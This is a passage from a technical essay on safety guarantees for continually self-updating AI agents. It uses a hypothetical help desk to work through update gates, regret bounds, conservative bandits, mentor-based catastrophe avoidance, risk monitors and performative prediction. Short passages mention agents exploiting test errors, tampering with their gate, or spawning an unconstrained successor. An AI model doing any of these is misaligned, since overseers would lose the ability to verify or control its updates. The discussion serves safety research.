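Ma and Wu also propose a way to choose the reference version that each candidate has to match. Suppose success on a task goes from 30% to 90% and then to 26%. A gate that allows a drop of up to 5 points from the original version accepts the last change. Feng and colleagues' Baseline policy has this weakness. Ma and Wu's gate replaces the reference with the newly adopted version when the test shows that the new version is at least as good on that task. The reference then cannot get worse unless a test result is wrong. This needs no extra data, because it uses results the gate already has.

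If the help desk's solve rate rises to 85% and the test confirms it, later candidates would have to come close to 85% rather than the original 80%. The company would need a separate reference for each kind of ticket it wants to protect, and each additional reference requires more evidence. With only about ten kettle complaints a week, it couldn't confirm an improvement on them quickly enough to protect that improvement.

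## Regret bounds and limits on cumulative loss

An error budget limits the chance that the gate adopts a bad update, but not the loss that update causes. A regret bound allows mistakes but limits how much more loss the agent accumulates than a stated policy would over a long run of tickets.

### The standard bound

Suppose the help desk has N versions of its agent and wants to do nearly as well as the best one without knowing in advance which one that is. The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, starts by giving every version a weight of 1. For each ticket, it picks a version at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then multiplies each version's weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that version's loss on the ticket, between 0 and 1, and η is a small positive number. Versions that do badly are gradually picked less often.

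The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. Let L be the algorithm's expected total loss after T tickets, and L* the total loss of the best version. The total weight can't be less than the best version's own weight, exp(−ηL*). It also has to shrink whenever the algorithm does badly. If the algorithm's expected loss on a ticket is m, a result of Hoeffding's shows that the new total is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8) times the old one. Multiplying these factors over all T tickets gives

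exp(−ηL*) ≤ N · exp(−ηL + η²T/8),

and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8.

The first term is the cost of finding the best version, and the second is the cost of reacting to every ticket. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes them equal, and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √( T ln N / 2 ).

With 90 versions, the regret is at most about 150 after 10,000 tickets and 1,500 after a million, so the limit on the average per ticket falls from 1.5% to 0.15%. Unlike the tests in earlier sections, the proof doesn't require the tickets to be independent or to come from a stable population.

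### What a total leaves open

The 1.5% is an average over all 10,000 tickets. The whole loss of 150 could still fall on 150 consecutive tickets, about one day's traffic, if the agent failed all of them and the best version would have solved them.

The same thing can happen with harmful errors. The incumbent is one of the 90 versions and would make about 50 harmful errors on 10,000 tickets, so the best version would make no more than that. Adding the regret gives at most 200 expected errors, or 2%, which is the company's tolerance. But the agent could make 155 of them in one week, an error rate of 15.5%, and five in each of the other nine.

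A regret bound alone therefore doesn't guarantee that any single update is safe. Hedge changes its weights after every ticket, and the bound applies to the total over thousands of these small updates, not to how the loss is divided among them. Regret also compares the agent only with the available versions. If all 90 give out customers' addresses, an agent that does so equally often has zero regret.

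### Conservative bandits

Hedge requires the result every version would have had on every ticket, but a help desk normally sees only the result of the version that answered. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who learns about a slot machine only by playing it. Over T tickets, regret can still grow in proportion to √T, but with N versions it now rises with √N instead of √(ln N), so trying many versions adds more regret.

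*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) puts a running limit on that cost. Its example is a fictional company, Zonlex, which wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. The agent's total earnings must always be at least a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned by then. The agent can risk any surplus above that minimum on trying something new.

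Suppose the help desk must keep 95% of what its baseline earns, and the baseline earns 0.8 a task, counting each solved ticket as 1. The minimum is then 0.76 a task. After 1,000 tasks, the agent has earned 790 against a minimum total of 760, a surplus of 30. Nobody knows anything about the new candidate, so the calculation assumes it will earn nothing. Each task it handles raises the minimum total by 0.76, and 30/0.76 is about 39.5, so the candidate may handle at most 39 tasks. If it failed all of them, the agent would still have earned 790, just above the minimum total of 789.6.

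When the surplus runs out, the agent returns to the baseline, which adds 0.04 to the surplus per task. The agent needs 19 baseline tasks to build up enough surplus for one more trial.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues build this rule into UCB, a standard method that always tries the option whose true reward could plausibly be the highest. Their version, Conservative UCB, first checks whether the surplus would stay above zero even if every tested option were only as good as its lower confidence limit. If not, it uses the baseline. As a candidate collects results, its lower limit rises and its trials count less against the surplus. Under the paper's simplest confidence limit, a candidate that solves 85% of tickets needs to handle about 7,300 before its lower limit reaches 76%. That formula allows for noisier rewards than yes-or-no results, and adapting it to tickets that are either solved or not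 cuts the number to about 1,550.

The theorem says that, with high probability, the agent meets the minimum at every moment, and that its regret against the best option is of order

√(K n G) + K G / ((1 − f) μ).

Here K is the number of candidates, n the number of tasks, G a factor that grows very slowly with n, μ the baseline's reward and f the share of it to keep. The first term is the ordinary regret, and the second is the extra regret from being cautious. For the help desk, (1 − f)μ is 0.04, so the second term is 25 times KG, but it hardly grows with time. A simpler plan is to use the baseline until the surplus could cover the worst possible loss before experimenting. Its guarantee is much weaker, because the factor of 25 multiplies the ordinary regret as well. Wu, Shariff and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case, even if it has to meet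 the minimum only at the end.

In a simulation with a baseline worth 0.5, one option worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, the method's average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB when the loss limit was 10%. A rival method that had to meet the loss limit only at the end had lower regret but exceeded the limit early on.

#### Saving up for a bad month

The surplus has no upper limit, so a long good record permits a long run of failures. After 50 weeks of 1,000 tickets each on the baseline, the help desk would have a surplus of 2,000, and an untested candidate could then fail 2,631 tickets in a row without breaking the rule. The rule allows this because it limits the company's total loss since the beginning.

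*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the expected reward of every action to reach the set share of the baseline's. Good results on earlier tickets therefore can't offset a worse action later. An untested candidate could still take a random 5% of tickets, because each ticket would have at least a 95% chance of going to the baseline. This is the same kind of mixture as in conservative policy iteration, and it limits the expected loss on every ticket instead of the total loss since January.

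The figure of 39 also depends on whether "earned" means expected or actual reward. If the baseline answered all 1,000 tickets, its expected reward was 800, so the 790 it received was slightly unlucky. The main theorem in *Conservative Bandits* uses expected reward, which would allow 52 trials. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the reward the agent actually received, which allows 39. The limit on actual reward is the relevant one for a company that needs the cash to operate.

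Two extensions bring the method closer to a real help desk. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the baseline's reward vary from case to case, so a week of unusually hard tickets doesn't count against the agent. It assumes that the reward depends linearly on measurable features of the case. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers actions that change what happens next. It notes that returning to the baseline may not rebuild the surplus immediately in this setting, for example if customers have learned to ask for refunds.

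All these methods limit how often the agent may act on a candidate, but they don't certify the candidate itself. Like the tests on fresh tickets, they require each candidate to stay fixed during its trial.

### Limits that the agent has to discover

A company may know what kind of harm it wants to avoid but not which actions cause it. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies an agent that must stay within a limit on every round while still learning where that limit lies.

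Suppose the rate of harmful refunds rises in proportion to the largest refund the agent may give, and the company estimates from its data that the increase is between 0.02 and 0.05 percentage points per dollar. With a tolerance of 2%, the highest acceptable refund is between $40 and $100, a range that narrows with each new result. The algorithm lets an ordinary learning method choose as if the limit were $100, so that the method doesn't overlook a good option. It then scales the choice back to $40, which is acceptable under every model still consistent with the data.

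Sridharan and Yoo prove that, with high probability, the agent never breaks the limit. When the limit is linear, as in this example, the agent's regret against the best acceptable choice is of order √T. The best earlier result they know of for that setting was of order T^(2/3). At 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 460. They also prove that if cautious actions reveal too little about where the limit lies, no algorithm that always stays within it can bring its average regret down to zero.

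The guarantee needs a starting set of actions that are certain to be acceptable, a known family of models that includes the true one, and a noisy measurement of the harm after each action. That harm is hard to measure at a help desk, where a customer may not notice a leaked address for months. But an action can also be an update, such as a new refund limit. For simple, numerical settings like this, the theorem could directly bound the risk of a series of updates.

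### Why regret may never vanish

In ordinary learning theory, an agent studies something fixed, its average regret falls towards zero, and eventually it has nothing left to learn. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) argue that this usually doesn't hold for a continually learning agent, because its memory and computing power are limited. Suppose the shop sells 500 products, each with its own faults, and the permission allows the agent only 30 notes. Even if no product ever changes, the agent has to keep dropping notes and writing new ones as different products come up, much as it would if the products were changing.

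If the agent loses 20 of every 1,000 tickets this way, its regret relative to an agent that remembered everything is 2% per ticket for as long as it runs. Kumar and colleagues propose judging agents by their long-run average reward within a fixed computing budget. Forgetting a discontinued kettle does not lower an agent's score on that measure.

Hedge's bound still holds when conditions change, because it is relative to the best single version used throughout. But when conditions keep changing, that version may perform poorly, and matching it then achieves little. A help desk that reports low regret should therefore also state what that regret is measured against.

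### Deviation regret

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a comparison that suits an agent that can't start again. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's behaviour, such as "always look up the order before refunding". At each step t, take the agent's actual history up to that point. Let Gₜ be the reward it can expect over the next H steps if it carries on as it is, and G′ₜ the reward if it applies the deviation from then on, with later rewards discounted in both cases. Deviation regret is the average difference,

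(1/T) · Σ ( G′ₜ − Gₜ ).

If an agent's deviation regret approaches zero for every deviation on a list, the agent is well adapted to the situations it has actually met, at least compared with the changes on that list. Ordinary regret can be low even when an agent has failed to adapt, because the comparison policy may have done badly too.

The measure ignores whether the agent should have got into its present situation. Elelimy and colleagues give an example with two states. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the good state and 1 in the bad one, and switching between them gives −10. With rewards discounted by half at each step, an agent in the bad state gets 2 by staying and −8 by going back, so it has no regret for staying. Going back becomes worthwhile only when each step's reward is weighted at more than about 92% of the one before. They think this is reasonable, since advice about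 a state the agent has left doesn't help it. This is a drawback for safety, because once the help desk has leaked a customer's address, the leak adds almost nothing to a long-run average, and the agent's later actions add no regret for it.

Estimating the measure from records uses the same importance weights as estimating a candidate's risk from old tickets. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as records accumulate, provided that the agent takes every available action with at least some fixed probability at every step. A help desk can't accept that condition if the available actions include giving out addresses. It could remove those actions, but then the measure wouldn't cover them.

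In their experiment, a simulated swimming robot learned for 50 million steps without being reset, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In all ten runs, the agent had lost the ability to learn by 20 million steps. The researchers then used saved copies of each agent's earlier network as deviations. When the agents failed, the best saved copy would almost always have done better. Choosing the best copy in hindsight somewhat overstates its advantage, but the result suggests that the help desk could benefit from regularly checking whether one of its old versions would now do better than the current one. That check finds a bad update after the company has adopted it.

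### When one mistake is too many

Bounds on total loss assume that later gains can make up for earlier losses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop that assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and larger disasters. The agent's payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and its score is the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period.

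A small average regret can still leave a high chance of catastrophe. If an agent runs a 0.01% risk of catastrophe on each of 10,000 tickets, the risks add up to a total regret of 1, an average of 0.01% per ticket. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

The agent may ask a mentor, such as a senior member of staff, what to do in the current case. It never sees the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Plaut and colleagues also assume that advice carries over between similar cases. If x and x′ are two tickets, using the mentor's answer to x′ on x lowers the payoff by at most a constant times the distance between them.

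#### Why occasional advice isn't enough

An impossibility theorem shows that if the agent asks its mentor about a shrinking share of cases, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

To see why, suppose that every ticket is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own correct answer out of two, and knowing one section's answer doesn't help the agent predict another's. The agent handles a million tickets and asks about 1,000 of them. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, on some 450,000 tickets. Nearby tickets have similar payoffs, which limits the danger of each error. In this construction, an error carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and 1 in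 40,000 on average. But after 450,000 errors, the agent has about a 1 in 75,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

The positive theorem rules out situations this irregular by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary theory, where no catastrophe is possible. For one version of the theorem, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which roughly means that an opponent choosing the cases can force only a limited number of mistakes on a good learner. The algorithm runs a form of Hedge over the possible policies and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the current case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor gave the answer the algorithm is about to use. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits the harm from each mistake. As a result, the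 total regret and the share of cases that need a question both go to zero over time.

The regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a case. With one feature and 10,000 tickets, that is about 2,150 questions before constants. With ten features it is about 8,000, which is nearly as much work as answering all the tickets. A customer's message has far more than ten features, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle but doesn't give the help desk a practical method. The guarantee is also limited by the quality of the mentor's answers.

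The theorem bounds the risk of the whole learning process, including every update Hedge makes to its weights as advice comes in. It stops applying if something changes the algorithm itself, for example an edit that makes the agent ask for advice less often.

#### Doing nothing

An agent may have no mentor available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) let the agent either use a policy it already has or abstain in each case. Abstaining always earns 0, while using the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is good in familiar cases, and its reward changes only gradually as cases become less familiar. If the reward is 1 in a familiar case and can fall by 0.5 for each unit of distance from it, the worst possible reward is −1 at a distance of 4 and −49 at a distance of 100.

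Liaw and Plaut prove two limits. If very unfamiliar cases are common enough that the average distance is infinite, any algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. This includes the many standard bandit methods that begin by trying everything once. If every case is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will fall to zero, because abstaining teaches the agent nothing about whether the policy would work. An agent that abstains forever loses out if the policy would have worked, but a single trial could be ruinous if it wouldn't.

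The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar cases, and stops acting in parts of that region where evidence shows that acting does harm. Its average regret falls to zero when cases are drawn independently from one fixed population. The algorithm reverses the burden of proof used by the gates in earlier sections, because it lets the agent act until there is evidence of harm. This is tolerable only because the region is small enough to limit the harm from each error.

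The bound gets exponentially worse as the number of features grows, so Liaw and Plaut consider it most meaningful when there are few. It also applies only to actions. The policy stays fixed, and the agent learns only when to use it. A help desk could use the idea to pass unfamiliar tickets to staff, but each new version of the agent would need a new estimate of where it can be trusted.

#### Golden Handcuffs

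Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious by giving it prior beliefs that allow for a reward of −V, where V is large, even though the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could improve its rewards only slightly but could reduce them greatly.

The agent follows its own plan until the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, when a mentor takes over. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that it will get −V from now on, and otherwise expects the best possible reward of 1. The predicted value is then (1 − p) − pV, which reaches −1 when p = 2/(V + 1). If V = 999, the mentor takes over once the agent thinks the probability of getting −V is 0.2% or more.

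Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from what they do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent falls clearly short of its best mentor on a shrinking share of steps, roughly T^(2/3) of the first T. In their schedule, a mentor starts a random turn at step t with probability t^(−1/3), which is 1% at the millionth step, but the turns get longer with time. If the agent values each step at 99% of the one before, a turn at that point lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still be taking about 70% of all steps. That share eventually approaches zero, but this would take a help desk agent a long time.

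The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise, such as "the agent has sent one customer's address to another". If V is large enough, the agent's own plan will never cause such an event before a mentor has. The required V doubles with each extra bit in the length of the program, so a harm that takes 20 more bits to describe needs a V about a million times as large. A larger V also requires more precedents, so if V is 100 times the minimum for some event, only mentors can cause its first nine occurrences. The weakness of this rule is that one careless mentor can supply the precedents.

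The theorem applies to good and bad novelty alike, so the agent also can't be the first to use a better method that no mentor has tried. The agent isn't computable as defined, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are still needed. Like the work on abstention, the theorem bounds actions. Ebtekar and Cohen admit that the agent might create a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

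### Bounding the risk of an action across theories

Instead of asking for help, an agent could estimate the probability of harm before each action and refuse when it is too high. But the estimate depends on how the world works, and several theories may fit the evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible and use its prediction of harm.

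Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as evidence arrives. If one of the theories is true, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This follows from Ville's inequality, the result behind the betting test. Whatever the evidence so far, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

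Suppose the help desk has ten theories about who reports faulty kettles, each with a prior probability of 10%. With δ = 0.05, the company can discard any theory whose posterior probability falls below 0.5%, and the chance of ever discarding the true one is at most 5%. Under one theory, fraudsters are using the kettle story and half the claims are false. While that theory's posterior probability is 1%, the company has to treat a refund without an order check as 50% likely to be wrong, however well the other theories fit. Once more evidence lowers the posterior to 0.1%, the company can discard the theory, and the bound becomes the highest probability of a wrong refund under any remaining theory.

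Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that keeps every theory. It multiplies each theory's predicted harm by its posterior probability, divides by δ times the true theory's prior, and takes the largest result. The bound is weak here because that divisor is 0.005, and dividing by 0.005 multiplies the result by 200. A theory with a posterior of 90% that predicts 0.1% harm gives a bound of 18%.

The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list. If the fraud takes a form that no theory describes, the bound can be wrong without warning. Posteriors over a realistic set of theories are also very hard to compute, and Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before anyone can build a practical guardrail. The bound is for judging actions as the agent runs. In principle, the company could treat "adopt this candidate" as an action and use each theory to estimate how likely the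 candidate is to exceed 2% harmful errors, but it would need theories about candidates, which are harder to write down than theories about kettles.

### Forecasting risk in use

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor for a running system that may change. They define risk as the expected size of the harm over a stated period, which fits the definition used for the help desk. The operator gets a risk budget with three parts, one for the system's data, one for its hardware, and one for its models and algorithms.

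The monitor can't observe risk directly, so it predicts how the system will interact with its users, measures how far the actual interactions differ, and looks for a change in one of the three components that could explain the difference. It then updates its model and forecasts again. At the help desk, the monitor might predict refunds on 3% of tickets and measure 6%. If it attributed the extra refunds to the agent's stored notes, it would raise the risk rating for data, and the system would reduce its use of those notes before the forecast risk passed the budget.

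Banerjee and Raju state theorems on regret, false alarms, detection delays, and staying within the risk budget both over a fixed period and in the long run, each under its own assumptions. They demonstrate the monitor on an illustrative example. Its weak point is probably inferring cause from behaviour. They acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify which component is responsible, and that the split into three is a working allocation. If refunds rose because customers had learned to ask for them, a model that includes only data, hardware and algorithms would have to attribute the rise to one of those.

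CENTRY mostly controls how the system uses its components, so it reacts to an update instead of deciding whether to allow it. It does give a new component a starting risk rating, based on what experts know about components of that kind. For a new set of notes, that rating would be the company's only risk estimate before customers see them, and it would not yet have been tested on any tickets.

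## When the agent changes the evidence it is judged on

Nearly every guarantee so far holds only if a candidate will face tickets like the ones in its test. An update can itself change which tickets arrive. Suppose a candidate's notes speed up refunds for faulty kettles. The candidate makes 5 harmful errors on 1,000 confirmation tickets, the gate adopts it, and customers hear about the quicker refunds. Soon false kettle claims make up 3% of all tickets, and the agent pays 60% of them. Its rate of harmful errors is then 0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 60%, or about 2.3%, which is above the tolerance. The company ran the test correctly, but the test tickets came from customers who were responding to the incumbent.

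An update can also change which tasks the agent receives and what data it is later trained on. If it makes the agent good at delivery questions, managers may start sending it disputed refunds too, and its solve rate will fall even though it has lost no skill. An agent that stops offering store credit also stops collecting evidence about whether store credit works, so next week's proposed updates will be based on narrower records.

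### Risk after customers respond

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of this problem. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Write θ for a version of the agent and D(θ) for the population of tickets that arrives when that version is in use. The performative risk of θ is

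PR(θ) = the expected loss of θ on tickets from D(θ).

The gate instead measures the loss of the candidate θ′ on tickets from D(θ), where θ is the incumbent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a company can observe D(θ′) only after deploying θ′.

For harmful errors, where the loss is 0 or 1, these two risks can't differ by more than the share of tickets that would have to change to turn one population into the other. Five errors in 1,000 tickets give an upper bound of 1.05%, so the help desk would stay within its risk tolerance if up to 0.95% of its tickets changed, but in the kettle example 3% changed. The company could release the candidate to a tenth of its customers first and measure the response, but fraudsters have less reason to adapt to an agent they seldom reach.

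### When retraining settles and when it doesn't

Perdomo and colleagues assume that similar versions bring in similar tickets. Their sensitivity condition is

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of versions.

The right-hand side is the distance between the two versions' parameters multiplied by the sensitivity, ε. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the tickets in one population would have to move for it to match the other.

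In repeated retraining, each new version is the one that does best on the tickets its predecessor brought in. The theorem assumes that the slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data, and that the loss curves upwards by at least γ everywhere. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to a stable version, one that retraining would leave unchanged, by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1 and the versions converge to the stable one.

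Suppose the help desk's agent keeps an estimate of the share of refund claims that are false, and checks claims more strictly when the estimate is higher. Each week it resets the estimate to the share it has just observed. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the estimate settles under repeated retraining if ε is below 1.

In the first case, strict checks deter some fraudsters, and the share of false claims is 12% minus half the current estimate. If the first estimate is 4%, the weekly shares are 10%, 7%, 8.5% and 7.75%. The gap between the estimate and 8% halves every week, so the estimate soon settles there.

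In the second case, fraudsters react more strongly, and the share is 17.6% minus 1.2 times the estimate. An estimate of 8% would still be stable, because it produces a share of 8%. But if the agent starts at 7%, the shares are 9.2%, 6.6%, 9.7% and 5.9%, and the gap from 8% grows by a fifth each week. After twelve weeks the estimate reaches zero, and from then on it alternates between 0% and 17.6%, so the agent is lenient in the weeks when fraud is common and strict when there is none.

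Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to settle if ε is γ/β or more, or if the loss lacks either property. They simulated a bank scoring 18,357 loan applicants, who could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds at low sensitivities and never settled at high ones. Only the lowest sensitivity met the theorem's condition, so retraining can settle in practice under somewhat weaker conditions.

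A settled agent can still be harmful. In the first case the agent's estimate is right, but 8% of claims are false. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the version with the highest performative risk when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can accurately forecast the outcomes it causes and still maximise that risk. Low regret does not rule out harm either. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), any online learner whose average regret falls to zero reaches stability, however customers respond. Perdomo and colleagues give a case where no single version is stable, so the stable solution must sometimes be a mixture of versions.

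The theory assumes that the same version always brings in the same tickets. Customers who keep asking for easy refunds after the company restores the old version break that assumption. The theory also requires curvature that neural networks generally lack, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that convergence isn't guaranteed if any one assumption fails. The help desk therefore can't calculate whether its weekly updates will converge. It can make smaller updates and leave each one in use long enough to see how customers respond before testing the next.

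### An architecture for agents that create their own evidence

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds an agent with this problem in mind. An agent that improves itself may produce its own training data, tests and components, whereas most guarantees assume that these come from outside the agent. Sengupta notes that breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the certificate, but the theorem's conclusion may still be true.

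His design keeps the language model frozen and changes a small "steering adapter" around it. The adapter is a list of short strategy instructions, such as "localize and edit early", each with a number that sets how often the agent uses it. Because the adapter has only a handful of numbers, the distance between two versions is easy to measure, as the sensitivity condition requires. The harness, which includes prompts, tools, step limits and memory, can also change, and every change creates a new recorded version. Controllers outside the agent make or check these changes and log the error budget used.

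One controller guards against forgetting by testing a new version of the adapter on up to four old tasks before applying the change. It computes an upper bound on the drop in performance, and if the bound is too high, it shrinks the step and tries again. It then limits the step size to the remaining allowance divided by ε. For example, with an allowance of 0.04 and ε = 0.2, the adapter may move by at most 0.2.

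A second controller decides on changes to the harness. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks with matching random seeds, and adopts the candidate only if

(lower confidence limit on the average gain) − ε · W₁ ≥ −0.02.

Rewards run from 0 to 1, W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the two versions' rewards, and ε is 0.1 by default. If the lower limit on the gain is 0.01 and W₁ is 0.2, the left side is −0.01 and the candidate passes. Each successive test gets a smaller share of a 5% error budget, on a schedule adapted from the Statistical Gödel Machine. Each test remains valid however often the controller checks the results.

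The term ε · W₁ is meant to correct for the shift that the candidate itself causes, but it probably doesn't measure that shift. Both versions face the same tasks in the test, so W₁ measures how differently they score, not how users will behave once the candidate is in use. A candidate that makes refunds easier could score exactly like the incumbent and receive no correction, even if more users then asked for refunds. The allowance of 0.02 per change also permits bio-creep, since ten accepted changes could lower the average reward by 0.2.

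The confidence limit is very cautious. With 1,000 tickets, its margin for the first test is about 11 percentage points even at the most favourable setting, so a candidate that raised the help desk's solve rate from 80% to 85% would normally fail.

#### What remains unproved

Sengupta takes every theorem from published work and doesn't prove that the parts remain valid when he combines them. It is an open question whether the error budget still holds when the agent writes its own proposals, because the agent may learn to exploit the errors the test allows. The operator must also choose ε, and Sengupta knows of no guaranteed way to estimate it in use. By default, the controller that guards against forgetting sets ε to 0.2 and the ratio β/γ to 1. Their product must be below 1, and these defaults meet that condition by assumption. He acknowledges that it may fail for large language models.

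#### The coding experiment

Sengupta tested the system on 52 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The table shows how many each model fixed.

| Frozen model | Without the controllers | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 34 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24 | 28 |

Some of the gain could come from the strategy instructions alone. On GPT-5.5, a control with the instructions but no learning fixed 29 bugs, which leaves a gain of five bugs. The GLM 5.2 figure in the middle column already comes from such a control.

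Each figure comes from a single run, and one result suggests that scores can vary by several bugs between runs. The full system left out the gate for harness changes because one round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other controllers combined. When Sengupta ran that gate alone on GPT-5.5, the agent fixed 36 bugs, more than the full system did. But the gate had accepted no changes, so the agent was running the same configuration as the control, which fixed 29. He attributes the difference to chance. If he is right, chance moved the score by seven bugs, more than the five he credits to the controllers. The difference could also arise because the system keeps the best repair from any attempt, including attempts by rejected candidates.

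The controller that guards against forgetting was active, but Sengupta raised its limit from 0.1 to 1.1 for these runs. The average reward on old tasks can't fall by more than 1, so keeping the drop below 1.1 guarantees nothing. The results therefore give modest evidence that the agent's search methods help it fix bugs, but almost no evidence that its certificates work.

One of those methods is relevant to keeping evidence clean. The agent writes its own tests from the bug report, and the system keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired code. The agent uses these tests while making the repair, and the benchmark's hidden tests run once, on the finished repair. A help desk agent could likewise practise on its own checks, as long as it cannot access the confirmation tickets.

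### How many versions the agent can reach

Even if customers never respond, an agent that keeps redesigning itself can make the evidence it is judged on uninformative. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of an agent that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score. At degree 999, it can match any labels on 1,000 different numbers, including random labels. A perfect score on those numbers would then be no evidence that it will classify new ones correctly.

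They measure the capacity of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Their main theorem is that learning remains possible for every population of examples if and only if the family of all models the agent could reach through its own changes has a finite VC dimension. If it does, a standard bound gives a sample size that is enough for any population. Otherwise, no sample size is enough for all populations, whatever the training algorithm. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough, because many small families can add up to a large one.

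For a finite family of M models, dividing α equally among them turns Hoeffding's margin into one that holds for all of them at once:

√( ln(M/α) / (2n) ).

If the company writes ten notes in advance and lets the agent switch each one on or off, there are 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, possible versions. With 1,000 tickets and 95% confidence, the margin is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a single version. With 100 notes, there are about 10³⁰ versions and the margin is about 19 points. If the agent may write up to 30 notes of 60 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about 10⁷²⁰⁰ versions, and the margin is far above 100 points, too wide to rule anything out.

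The exact calculation for rare errors again needs fewer tickets, but it still needs more as notes are added. To show that any one of the thousand versions makes harmful errors on fewer than 2% of tickets, the company could allow at most 4 errors in 1,000 tickets instead of 12. With 100 notes, even a version with no errors in 1,000 tickets would fail the test, and the company would need about 3,600 tickets without an error. In return, one set of tickets would cover every later switch between those versions.

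#### A gate with a cap on capacity

The two-gate rule that Wang and colleagues propose differs from the rule with the same name in the theory of agent harnesses. A change must keep the agent inside a family whose capacity the company capped beforehand. It must also beat the incumbent on test data by 2v + s, where v is the margin for the whole family and s is the smallest improvement worth having. The proof takes one line. If r is the error rate on the test and R the true risk, then

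R(new) ≤ r(new) + v ≤ r(old) − v − s ≤ R(old) − s.

Every accepted change therefore lowers the true risk by at least s, with the stated probability for the whole series. If s is one percentage point, a help desk that fails on 20% of tickets could accept at most 20 changes before its failure rate reached zero. The company can reuse the same tickets for all these decisions if it fixes the family, v and s before looking at the tickets. It must also keep the agent from changing the gate, as with any protected evaluator.

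The rule is hard to satisfy. The margin for the thousand versions is 7.3 points when it covers errors in both directions, so a candidate would have to solve almost 95% of the test tickets to replace an incumbent that solves 80%.

#### Does the limit apply to large neural networks?

A large network easily meets the theorem's condition, but the resulting guarantee is nearly useless. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has a finite number of possible settings, so its capacity is bounded however often the company retrains it. But getting the margin for that whole family down to 5 points would take about 15 trillion tickets. In practice, large networks often learn well from far less data than such bounds require, because the bounds cover the worst possible population and real data is easier to learn from. Likewise, infinite capacity rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't mean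 the agent will fail at a particular help desk.

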